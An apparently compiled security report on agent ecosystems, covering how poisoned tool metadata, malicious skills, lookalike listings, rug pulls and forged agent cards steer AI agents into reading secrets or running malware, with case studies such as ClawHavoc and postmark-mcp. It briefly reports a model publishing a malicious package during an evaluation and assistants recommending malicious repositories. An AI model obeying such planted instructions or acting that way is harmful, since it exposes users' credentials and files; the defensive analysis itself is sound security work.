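# Threat modelling for agent ecosystems: compromised tool registries, impersonated agents and manipulated marketplaces

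## The parts of an agent ecosystem and who trusts whom

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools on a user's behalf. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. Outside developers write many of these tools, along with instructions for particular jobs, and publish them in public catalogues that users, and sometimes agents, search. Agents can also find other agents there and pass work to them. The agents, the catalogues, the publishers and the software that connects them make up an agent ecosystem. Its central security problem is that an agent acts with its user's credentials on text and code written largely by strangers.

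Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. A threat model has five parts. The assets are what the defender wants to protect, which for an agent means files, passwords, money and anything else the user's accounts can reach. The adversaries are the parties who might attack those assets, each from some starting position. Entry points are the places where an adversary can put something into the system. Trust boundaries are the points where data or code passes from one party's control to another's and should be checked. The assumptions are what the analyst takes for granted, and they should be read closely because the model does not cover attacks that break them.

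### One request from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and executes the model's tool calls. An MCP server offers tools to a host. A client is a connector that the host creates for each server. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server should not be able to see into another. The host therefore has to enforce every boundary between servers.

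Suppose a user wants her agent to answer questions about the weather. She searches a registry, a public catalogue where people and programs find MCP servers or agents. Each entry is called a listing. She picks a weather server and adds it to her host's configuration file. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) explain that the file holds a command that starts a program on her own machine if the server is local, or a web address if it is remote. It also holds any key or password the server needs.

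The host connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns the tool metadata, which consists of each tool's name, description and parameter list. The model will use this metadata to decide when and how to use each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with a one-line description in plain English and one required parameter, a city name or zip code. The server's author writes all the metadata. The host then merges the tools of every installed server with its own built-in tools into a single list.

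When the user types her question, the host sends its standing instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far together to the model. The model compares the question with the tool descriptions and returns the name of a tool with values for its parameters. The host runs the call and returns the result to the model, which calls another tool or writes the answer.

Text from the server's author has now reached the model twice, once as metadata and once as a result. A language model cannot reliably tell a description it should consult from an order it should obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where a model will read them, so that the model follows them. Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's metadata or the results it returns.

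A person could still step in before the call runs. The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends (with the word "should") that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, so a host that never asks for approval still conforms. Li and Gao examined four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and report that hosts ask for approval before each call by default but also offer an auto-run mode that skips this step.

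### Where the files are

Some registries store the files they list. These include npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and Smithery, which specialises in MCP servers. Others, such as mcp.so and Pulse MCP, mainly keep an index with a name, a description and a link to files stored elsewhere. Li and Gao studied four registries of this second kind and found that GitHub, the code-hosting site, held the files for 52,102 of the 52,539 listed servers.

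A registry that stores files can examine the same copy it hands out. If the registry only links to files, whoever controls the address on the day of installation decides what the user receives, and the registry's page may look the same as it did a year earlier. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again.

The official MCP Registry, which has the backing of Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among others, also links. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. This is a basic form of provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who published a listing and what it was built from. The registry does not scan server code. It leaves that to the package stores beneath it and to the marketplaces above it, which copy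 its entries at regular intervals, perhaps once an hour. (A marketplace, in this sense, is a registry that also ranks, rates or sells its entries; the word also covers markets in which agents trade for their users.)

A user who installs from such a marketplace relies on several operators. One has checked the name and another may have scanned the code, but quite possibly none of them has read the tool descriptions.

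### Skills and agent cards

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, the agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent loads the full instructions when it decides that the skill fits the task, and loads scripts and reference files only when the instructions call for them. The description therefore serves the same purpose as a tool's metadata. ClawHub, the public skill registry of the OpenClaw agent project, accepts both uploaded folders and links to a source, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the registry's operator and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

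In April 2025, Google released a separate standard for agents that deal with other agents, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An agent using A2A publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills and address and explains how callers should authenticate. These skills are only abilities the agent claims to have, not folders of instructions. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's own domain (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The A2A Project also provides for curated registries of cards, aimed at companies and specialised marketplaces.

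An agent decides whether to delegate a task to another agent by reading the skills listed on that agent's card. It can check little else, because the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller sees the card, the task's progress and its output, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes the card as a "self-describing manifest". Self-description is a weakness because the party that writes the card has the most to gain from making it flattering.

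### How many listings there are

Published counts measure different things, so the table lists them separately. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compiles the first three skill counts from earlier studies.

| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | 67,057 MCP servers | Six registries: four that link, two that store | Li and Gao |
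| December 2025 | 15,082 skills | One marketplace | Pandey and colleagues |
| About a month later | 73,193 skills | The same marketplace | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 238,180 unique skills | Three distribution platforms and GitHub | Pandey and colleagues |
| 31 May 2026 | 67,453 skills | ClawHub only, latest public version of each | Koc and colleagues |

Only the December count and the one a month later can be compared directly. They show nearly fivefold growth, though a more thorough crawl could account for part of it. The March figure is larger partly because it covers more places. The server figure is more than a year old and adds up totals across registries, so it may count a server more than once if several registries list it. Even after any plausible correction, the totals would still be more than a team of human reviewers could read.

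### What an installation hands over

A program has ambient authority when it can use every permission of the session it runs in, without presenting a specific permission for each act. Agents mostly work this way. If the user is logged in to her mail and her company's files, the agent is in effect logged in to them too. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill creates no new privilege, but it lets the skill direct an agent that already has plenty.

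This sets up an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. For example, the description in a calculator's listing might include an instruction for the model to read a private file before adding any numbers. The publisher cannot open the file, but the agent can. The host will fetch it with the user's permissions and pass its contents to the calculator as another parameter, without any password leaking or access control failing.

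Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026 to see how much authority the skills had. Half contained evidence that they could run commands on the user's machine, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could reach credentials. Only 5.4% were judged suspicious or malicious, so most of the skills with these capabilities are benign. A language model inferred the capabilities from the skills' files. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox, about one in twelve used a command shell, but this is a lower bound because one trial run exercises few of a skill's code paths. The sample also deliberately excludes the most and least popular skills, so it does not give rates for the marketplaces as a whole.

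The skill format has a field in which an author can name tools to approve in advance. The field looks like a permission list, but in at least one major agent it removes the confirmation prompts for the named tools and leaves every other tool available.

Assessing each listing's authority separately also understates the danger. According to the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026), users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and the risk depends on the session as a whole. A mail server and a file reader may each be harmless alone, but a model that has access to both and has read one poisoned description could read documents and email them out.

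An ordinary software package also runs with the privileges of whoever starts it, so ambient authority is nothing new. But anything harmful in a package has to be in its code, which scanners can search, whereas a tool can also do harm through its metadata. That metadata is prose, and Li and Gao point out that static analysis, the automated inspection of code without running it, does not cover it. A function in a package does nothing until a program calls it, but a tool description can influence the model as soon as it enters the list, and can even affect how the model uses another publisher's tool. Phones and browsers enforce the permissions that an app or extension declares, so developers tend to ask for too much, because their software cannot use what it did not request. Skill authors face no such limit, and Pandey and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with 59% of the 770 listings that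 declared any tools understating what their files could do.

Earlier extension stores had some of the same problems. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found weak vetting, arbitrary names and publishers who could change a skill's behaviour after approval. Researchers who examined OpenAI's former ChatGPT plugins worried about third-party authors and the system's reliance on natural-language descriptions. Today's skills still have third-party authors and rely on such descriptions, and they add scripts that run on the user's machine.

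### Two stages of attack

Li and Gao split an attack on this system into two stages. In the first, the adversary gets a hostile server into a registry, or takes over one already there, so that users find and install it in the normal way. In the second, after installation, the server's metadata reaches the model and steers which tools it calls and with what parameters. The adversary enters through a submission form or a linked code repository in the first stage, and through a description or an error message in the second. The trust boundaries also differ, since the registry ought to check what publishers submit and the host ought to check the calls the model returns. In Li and Gao's tests, the hosts mostly ran whatever call the model returned.

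In this threat model, registries and hosts are assumed to be "honest-but-flawed", meaning that their operators do not attack anyone but check too little. The AI model itself is assumed to be uncompromised and communication between the parts secure. In the second stage, the adversary controls only its own server's metadata. Attacks that succeed with such limited power are more worrying because they need no break-in and no malicious code.

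The same assumptions exclude an intruder who has broken into a registry, and the model doesn't cover agents that deal with other agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other agent protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. It sorts threats by what they damage: identity and access control, the supply chain, or reliable operation. That scheme can include impersonation between agents, but it gives less detail about the order in which an attack unfolds. The two-stage model is the better guide to where a defender can interrupt an attack, provided the list of adversaries is longer than Li and Gao's.

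Six adversaries matter in an agent ecosystem:

- A false publisher opens an account and submits something new. It may be a lookalike listing, whose name or appearance imitates a trusted one; Li and Gao give the example of "github-mcp" in place of "github".
- A hijacker takes over an honest publisher's account, access token or abandoned address, and with it the publisher's reputation and existing users. This is one route to a rug pull, in which a listing behaves well until people trust it and then changes to do harm. A patient false publisher can manage the same thing alone.
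- An intruder in the platform breaks into the registry or marketplace itself and can alter many listings at once, including those of publishers who made no mistake.
- A self-promoting seller may offer a product that works perfectly well. The aim is to have agents choose it over better or cheaper rivals, through slanted descriptions or through a Sybil attack, the use of many false identities to gain influence over ratings, counts or votes.
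- A false agent publishes a card that claims another agent's identity, or abilities it does not have, in order to receive work and the data that comes with it.
- An AI agent acting outside its instructions may have no human attacker behind it. It holds genuine credentials and passes every identity check, so a defence that only asks who is calling will let it through.

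## How malicious listings get into a registry

A fake publisher needs only an account and something to upload. In late January and early February 2026, a handful of them uploaded several hundred malicious skills to ClawHub, the OpenClaw project's public registry. The security company Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. At about the same time, an older criminal operation called SmartLoader placed a fake MCP server in registries that developers trusted.

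The two campaigns relied on four weaknesses. Registries published listings without review and allowed names that resembled trusted ones. They presented copied projects with an apparent community of contributors as established software. They also carried documentation with instructions to install something harmful first.

### Publishing without review

ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old upload a skill, according to The Hacker News, so an attacker with a new account only had to wait a week. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no evidence that anyone scanned the listings with security tools. Many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of a skill's main file, and the team found its first malicious skill within a few minutes of looking.

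MCP registries had a similar weakness. For OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, researchers submitted a proof-of-concept malicious listing to 11 of them, and nine accepted it. The company's announcement does not name the registries or describe the listing, so it is hard to know whether a careful reviewer would have recognised it as malicious, or whether a security check stopped it at the other two. The result is still good evidence that a stranger could get a listing into most of the registries tested.

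AI models, as well as people, can publish malicious listings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, during an evaluation, one of its models had published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages.

### Lookalike names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will type by accident or mistake for the real one. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 29 skills that imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Most had a string of random characters at the end, a few doubled a letter or added a short ending, and one was called "clawhub".

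A registry that only requires unique names cannot stop an attacker from using a near copy of an existing name. An attacker can also upload the same skill many times by adding random endings to its name. OpenSourceMalware found 28 copies of an "auto-updater" skill from the same account. The copies presumably took up more of the search results, and removing one would have left 27 others.

Attackers imitate publishers as well as products. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a GitHub account whose name differed by one character from an established developer's and whose profile closely copied the developer's own. The fake account published an MCP server containing malware. The official MCP Registry's ownership check would not help much here, because the attacker did control the lookalike account.

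### Cloned projects with invented contributors

A developer who doesn't recognise a publisher may look for other signs of trust, such as how many people have copied or contributed to the project. SmartLoader's operators set out to fake those signs. The operation was first noticed in early 2024 and had mostly targeted people looking for pirated software. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes its move into MCP servers.

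The attackers began with a real MCP server, written by an engineer at OpenAI, that let AI assistants read sleep and readiness data from the Oura Ring, a health tracker. About three months before Straiker's report of 5 February, one GitHub account made an unaltered copy of the project, known as a fork, and four more accounts forked that copy. A project with several forks looks as if people use it. About a month later, a new account published a version containing malware. Its contributor list included the accounts that had made the forks but not the original author. The attackers then submitted this version to registries, including MCP Market, where it appeared next to legitimate servers.

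The source code matched the original, but the downloadable release had an extra file containing the malware. This file was a heavily disguised script with the name of an ordinary text file. When a user ran it, the script set up scheduled tasks that looked like parts of a Windows audio driver, then installed StealC, which collects saved browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, cloud tokens and SSH keys (files that developers use to log in to other machines). The attack succeeded as soon as a developer ran the download, without relying on any error by a language model.

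The file in the release is strong evidence of an attack, but Straiker has weaker evidence about who took part. It judged at least five accounts to be fake because they were new, had similar activity patterns and made their changes at about the same time. It also treats the absence of the original author's name as decisive proof of coordination. But anyone can fork a clean public project, so a fork does not show that its owner was involved, and an honest developer who uploads a copy without its history would also remove the original author's name. Straiker does not report how many people installed the server.

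SmartLoader's use of AI tools as bait grew during the spring. By July 2026, Island had confirmed about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from the wider operation, created by about 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories were presented as skills or MCP servers. One advertised 263 tools for Databricks, a data-analysis platform, but its download contained only a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts and the disguised script, with no server.

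Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public registries, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Island could not tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them from GitHub automatically. If a registry collects listings automatically, an attacker can get listed without contacting it. Some registries reproduced the repository's documentation along with its download link, which put the attacker's instructions on a page that looked more trustworthy than the original.

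A user who asks an agent to find a tool may never open a registry. Island tested what three assistants would recommend. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini recommended a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT described the same one as the best place to start. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a safe one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It repeated the attacker's installation steps, including advice to click through a security warning. In other runs, Claude Code noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. Island doesn't report the number of runs, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show that tools still need to be reviewed when an agent recommends them.

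### ClawHavoc and the harmful prerequisite

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an AI assistant that runs on the user's computer. It can execute commands and change files, and many people connect it to their email and messaging accounts. OpenClaw and ClawHub both became popular very quickly at the start of 2026.

The campaign's first skills appeared on 27 January. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 by 29 January and a much larger group between 31 January and 2 February. It traced 386 skills to seven accounts, and one account, hightower6eu, had published 354 of them. (The write-up also gives 386 as the size of the second group alone, but the breakdown by account adds up to 386 for both groups together.) *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, covers 314 skills from hightower6eu, all of which VirusTotal judged malicious.

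The skills were advertised as tools that OpenClaw's early users might want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools and 34 trading bots for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Another 17 were advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google office tools.

Most of the skills worked in the same way. The documentation looked professional and, in the early skills, ran to 500 to 700 lines. A prerequisites section listed a helper program as essential. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub, open it with a password given in the text and run the program inside. The password kept automatic scanners from inspecting the archive. Mac users were told to paste a command from a text-sharing site into the Terminal, the Mac's command window. The command displayed an official-looking web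 address while a disguised part of it fetched malware from the attackers' server.

Security researchers already knew this trick from ClickFix scams, in which a web page persuades visitors to paste a harmful command as the supposed fix for a problem. A person can follow a skill's installation steps by hand, but an agent that loads the skill may treat them as ordinary setup and carry them out itself. Koi and OpenSourceMalware mainly describe people being deceived. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes the same text as a way to make the agent install the program. None of these accounts establishes whether people or agents carried out the steps more often.

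On Windows, the download was a trojan that could record keystrokes and capture passwords and API keys. On a Mac, the malware targeted passwords in the system keychain, browser data, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, SSH keys, and files in the desktop and documents folders. Koi and VirusTotal both identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a new strain of a different family, NovaStealer. They may disagree because OpenSourceMalware analysed a different file from the same server. Both programs steal much the same things.

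Six of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit did not fit this pattern closely enough for Koi to include them in ClawHavoc:

- Three asked for a fake authentication tool. OpenSourceMalware considers these part of the same campaign because they used the same server.
- Two were working Polymarket search tools with a hidden line of code, among hundreds of honest ones, that gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever someone ran a search.
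- One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's own file of credentials to an outside address.

A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the Polymarket tools, because the harmful part was in their code. The typical ClawHavoc skill had almost no code in its uploaded files, and the harm came from following its instructions. VirusTotal gives the example of a "Yahoo Finance" skill that no antivirus engine flagged, although several engines detected the Windows program that its instructions led to, and 16 detected the Mac one.

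OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators several times by email and on social media before OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied on Twitter. The researchers understood from his reply that the team would not remove the skills, most of which were still in the project's public GitHub repository. ClawHub later deleted at least three of the publishers' accounts, including the largest. Steinberger also let signed-in users report skills, and the registry now hides any skill that more than three people have reported. Users can now act quickly against malware, but someone with four accounts could also hide an honest competitor's skill.

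*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found that even after these first steps, users could still install eight of the 76 skills it confirmed as malicious on 5 February. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 9 February that ClawHub had begun to scan every new skill with VirusTotal, a measure that OpenClaw itself described as "not a silver bullet".

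### The dispute over MCP's launch mechanism

To launch a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration. Beyond its registry test, OX Security argues that this launch mechanism is itself a vulnerability, because Anthropic's official software kits run whatever command they receive.

The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that lets users add their own MCP server by typing the command that starts it. They found that the program would run any operating-system command typed there, then report an error because no MCP server had started. They later found related weaknesses in other products and executed commands on six live commercial platforms. OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable.

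Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and declined to change the protocol. It told OX, in a statement that appears in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, that this was not a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also said that sanitising input (checking it and removing anything dangerous before use) is the client developer's job. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of starting servers.

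Anthropic's argument is strongest when a user edits the configuration on her own computer, because the mechanism is meant to start programs and she has chosen which one to start. The argument is much weaker for a web service that accepts a configuration from a stranger, since the operator of the machine is never asked for permission. It is also weak for Windsurf, a coding tool in which OX found that injected text could cause a command to run without any action by the user.

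OX replies that tens of thousands of developers will not each discover and fix the problem, whereas one change to the official kits would protect all of them. It proposes that the kits accept only commands on an approved list, or only those declared in a manifest. That would probably prevent many careless mistakes, but a list can be bypassed. OX's researchers did this in Upsonic, one of the affected products, by passing extra options to programs on its existing list of approved commands.

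Neither proposal would do much about a malicious listing. A user who installs a malicious MCP server from a registry wants her host to start it. The harm is in the server program itself, so the command that starts it may look exactly like the command for a legitimate server.

### How common malicious listings are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 17% to about 0.1%. According to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, the security company Bitdefender reported in early February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about 0.1%.

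| Source | Date | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42 | Early February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi, first audit | Early February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Later in 2026 | 131 | About 134,000 | 0.1% |

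The range is partly due to timing. In the first weeks, ClawHub was so small that copies uploaded in a single campaign could make up a tenth of it. By 16 February, Koi had found more than twice as many malicious skills, but the registry had nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell. The much larger total in the scan by Etteib and colleagues comes from three marketplaces, including ClawHub.

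The definitions differ even more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills that a person had confirmed as malicious, and they did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so their 76 is a minimum and doesn't contradict Koi's 341. The 13.4% in the same report is the share of skills with at least one critical security issue according to the scanner, such as a download from an untrusted source, and is not a malware rate. Etteib and colleagues looked mainly for harmful instructions and largely excluded attacks in program code. They also counted offensive security tools separately, and including those would raise their total from 131 to 211.

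Researchers use "prompt injection" to mean different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, while Guo and colleagues describe it as nearly absent from theirs. Yet Guo and colleagues use a ClawHavoc skill with a false prerequisite as their example of how prompt injection reaches agents. The disagreement seems to be largely about whether an instruction to download and run malware counts as an attack on the agent or as a way to deliver harmful code.

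Duplicates inflate nearly all the counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted multiple versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if someone republished it under a new name or from another account. Koi's list also gives each copy its own entry, although the 335 ClawHavoc skills fall under only 15 headings. OpenSourceMalware's total of 386 has no denominator and includes at least one skill that its own researchers marked as not malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a larger count from the Chinese security company Antiy, of 1,184 malicious skills in one campaign on ClawHub.

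A few publishers dominate the data on malicious skills. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published from 50 ClawHub accounts, and two of those accounts were responsible for 81% of them. In 86.3% of the samples, the attack relied on a false prerequisite, often a variant of the helper program from ClawHavoc. In an earlier public collection of 157 samples, 55% came from a single upload of skills that imitated commercial brands.

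Some of this concentration arises because the researchers started from skills that security companies had already reported and then looked for more from the same accounts, which favours large, well-known campaigns. But in its first audit, Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and still attributed 335 of the 341 malicious ones to ClawHavoc. The other six were about 0.2% of the skills it examined.

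A high percentage can therefore mean that one attacker uploaded the same thing hundreds of times. It is weak evidence of how many attackers there are, and weaker evidence of how many people they harmed. Download counts do not establish the number of people harmed either. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu's skills, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate such numbers, and a download does not show that anyone followed the instructions.

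Counting listings also gives little weight to rare attacks. Guo and colleagues found a small group of skills that targeted the agent itself by interfering with its sessions, identity or the priority of its instructions. A registry that blocked every false prerequisite could still admit these skills.

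## How a trusted listing turns malicious

A registry may check a listing on the day its publisher submits it, but a user may install it months later, and her agent may then use it every day for a year. The listing may have changed since the check, yet people and programs still rely on the result. Computer scientists call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

An MCP server can change without the user installing anything. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, a server can replace its tool definitions after the user has approved them, and the client has no built-in way to detect the change. The protocol also doesn't require a log of tool calls. A user who hears about a malicious change weeks later may therefore have no record of what the agent did in the meantime.

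*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes rug pulls to a lack of content-addressing. Content-addressing means identifying a file by a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing even one letter changes the fingerprint, so a host that kept the fingerprint of an approved tool description could check it against the description the server sends today. The catalogue lists several forms of rug pull. A publisher can swap the tool descriptions after an audit, redirect the server's address to another machine, or add a backdoor to the code without changing how the tools look from outside. The malicious change can also come through a package the server depends on, or through a series of edits each too small to raise an alarm.

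Ordinary features of the host make this easier. Li and Gao found that hosts fetch the latest tool metadata, without validating it, when the user restarts the host, switches a server off and on, or edits the configuration. In one common display style, the host shows only a server's name and connection status, so the user would not see a new description. Many local servers start with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. If the configuration specifies the latest version, the user can receive new code whenever the server starts.

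The security company Noma argues that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*). *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people reuse and maintain skills, offers some support, since 53% of the skills that developers adopted received no updates afterwards. A malicious change would not reach those copies. But a developer who copied a skill while it was malicious would also miss the repair, and anyone who installs a skill after the change gets a harmful version that still carries the clean version's good reputation.

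The attacker who uses the gap can be the publisher, the owner of a web page that the listing points to, the hijacker of someone else's account, or an intruder in the platform.

### The publisher changes the content

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. Its official MCP server, which is on GitHub, lets AI assistants send emails through the service. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the server's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp, the name of the official project. The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version had one extra line of code, which sent the developer a blind copy of every email an agent sent. Koi, which discovered the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

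Neither the model nor the user could easily have noticed the theft. The server's code added the extra recipient, so it did not appear in the tool's description or in the parameters the model filled in. A user who approved each email would have seen the right address and text, then an accurate report that the email had been sent. The attack did not use prompt injection, so even a model perfectly resistant to it would not have prevented the theft.

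Koi says postmark-mcp betrayed trust it had earned over time, citing 15 versions that worked flawlessly, a developer with a real name and many legitimate projects, and a general pattern of tools behaving well for months before turning malicious. The 15 versions are real, but the dates in The Hacker News leave only two days between the first upload and the malicious version, too little time to build much of a record. Users probably trusted the package more because of Postmark's name, which makes it a lookalike listing as well as a rug pull. The developer's reputation may also have helped, since the same account maintained 31 other packages.

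The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi gives a rate of 1,500 a week, which fits if the package was available for little more than a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of those weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. From this it estimated that about 300 organisations were using the server and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer, though it describes these figures as guesses. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News gives a count of emails that the developer actually received.

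Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing ones kept sending blind copies of emails until users removed them. Postmark said it had no involvement in the package and that its own services were unaffected.

A larger case followed in July 2026 on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular tool for coordinating AI agents, whose GitHub project includes useful skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records.

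| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a domain that imitates Paperclip's name, sets up a lookalike organisation on GitHub and copies the entire project into it |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, including 2,264 for one of them; the skills are still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip program but leaves the skills clean |
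| 11 July | The attacker adds the same malicious setup guide in seven places, which weaponises the skills; they appear on the site's trending list that day |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and researchers spot it in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker publishes a second package on PyPI, and researchers spot it within an hour |
| 30 July | The attacker adds code that starts the malware automatically when someone installs the copied program |
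| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills late in the day |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs |

The listings kept their names and install counts when the content behind them changed. A user who looked at one on 12 July saw a skill that thousands of people had apparently installed, with nothing to show that the earliest installers had received different content.

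The attacker also exploited how agents load skills in stages. In the Paperclip skills, the main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent opened only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Several skills sent the agent to another skill in the family, which pointed to the guide. Someone who reviewed only one skill's main file could therefore find nothing wrong.

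The guide called the attacker's copy of Paperclip the only supported version and warned agents not to use the genuine package. An agent that followed it would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations, including the configuration of AI coding tools, for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. Because agents downloaded the program each time they followed the guide, the attacker could replace it without changing the skills again.

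By 2 August, the skills.sh install counts for all the skills in the family added up to more than 1.7 million. Someone who installed six of the skills would add six to that total, and repeat installs would add more. Zenity Labs saw individual counters of nearly 300,000, and six of that size would make up almost the whole total. If most people installed the full set, there would be fewer than 300,000 people, possibly far fewer. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean, and an agent that never needed to set up Paperclip may never have opened the guide. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many victims there were. It advises treating a machine as compromised if the malware ran on it, and otherwise treating an installation as an exposure to investigate.

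The same attacker's two PyPI packages had a much shorter run than the malicious skills, which stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported the first package, and Mańkowski reported the second. Because the same person was distributing much the same credential stealer in the same month, this is probably about as fair a comparison of two registries as real incidents allow. It suggests that far more people are looking for malware on PyPI. But the packages were also easier to catch, because the stealer was in their code, which scanners routinely check, while the skills only contained an instruction to fetch it. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, so quick reporting did not stop all downloads at once.

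Removal from skills.sh, like the deletion of postmark-mcp, did not delete existing copies. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may survive in other repositories, on sites that collect skills from elsewhere, and on users' machines.

### The listing stays the same, but its target changes

An attacker can also turn a skill malicious without editing it. The security company AIR demonstrated this on real users in June 2026. It built a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed the user about a brand and promised to produce a web page for it with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour.

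AIR first made the skill look credible by getting it listed in a marketplace on GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026). The marketplace held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. Its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. The stars were for the whole marketplace, but anyone who looked at the skill there saw them too. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read a skill's files before installing it.

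Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's text, which required the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as the final authority, install the Stitch software if it was missing, and handle the details without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new and fast-changing tool. Only the documentation address was wrong. It included the product's name, but the domain belonged to AIR.

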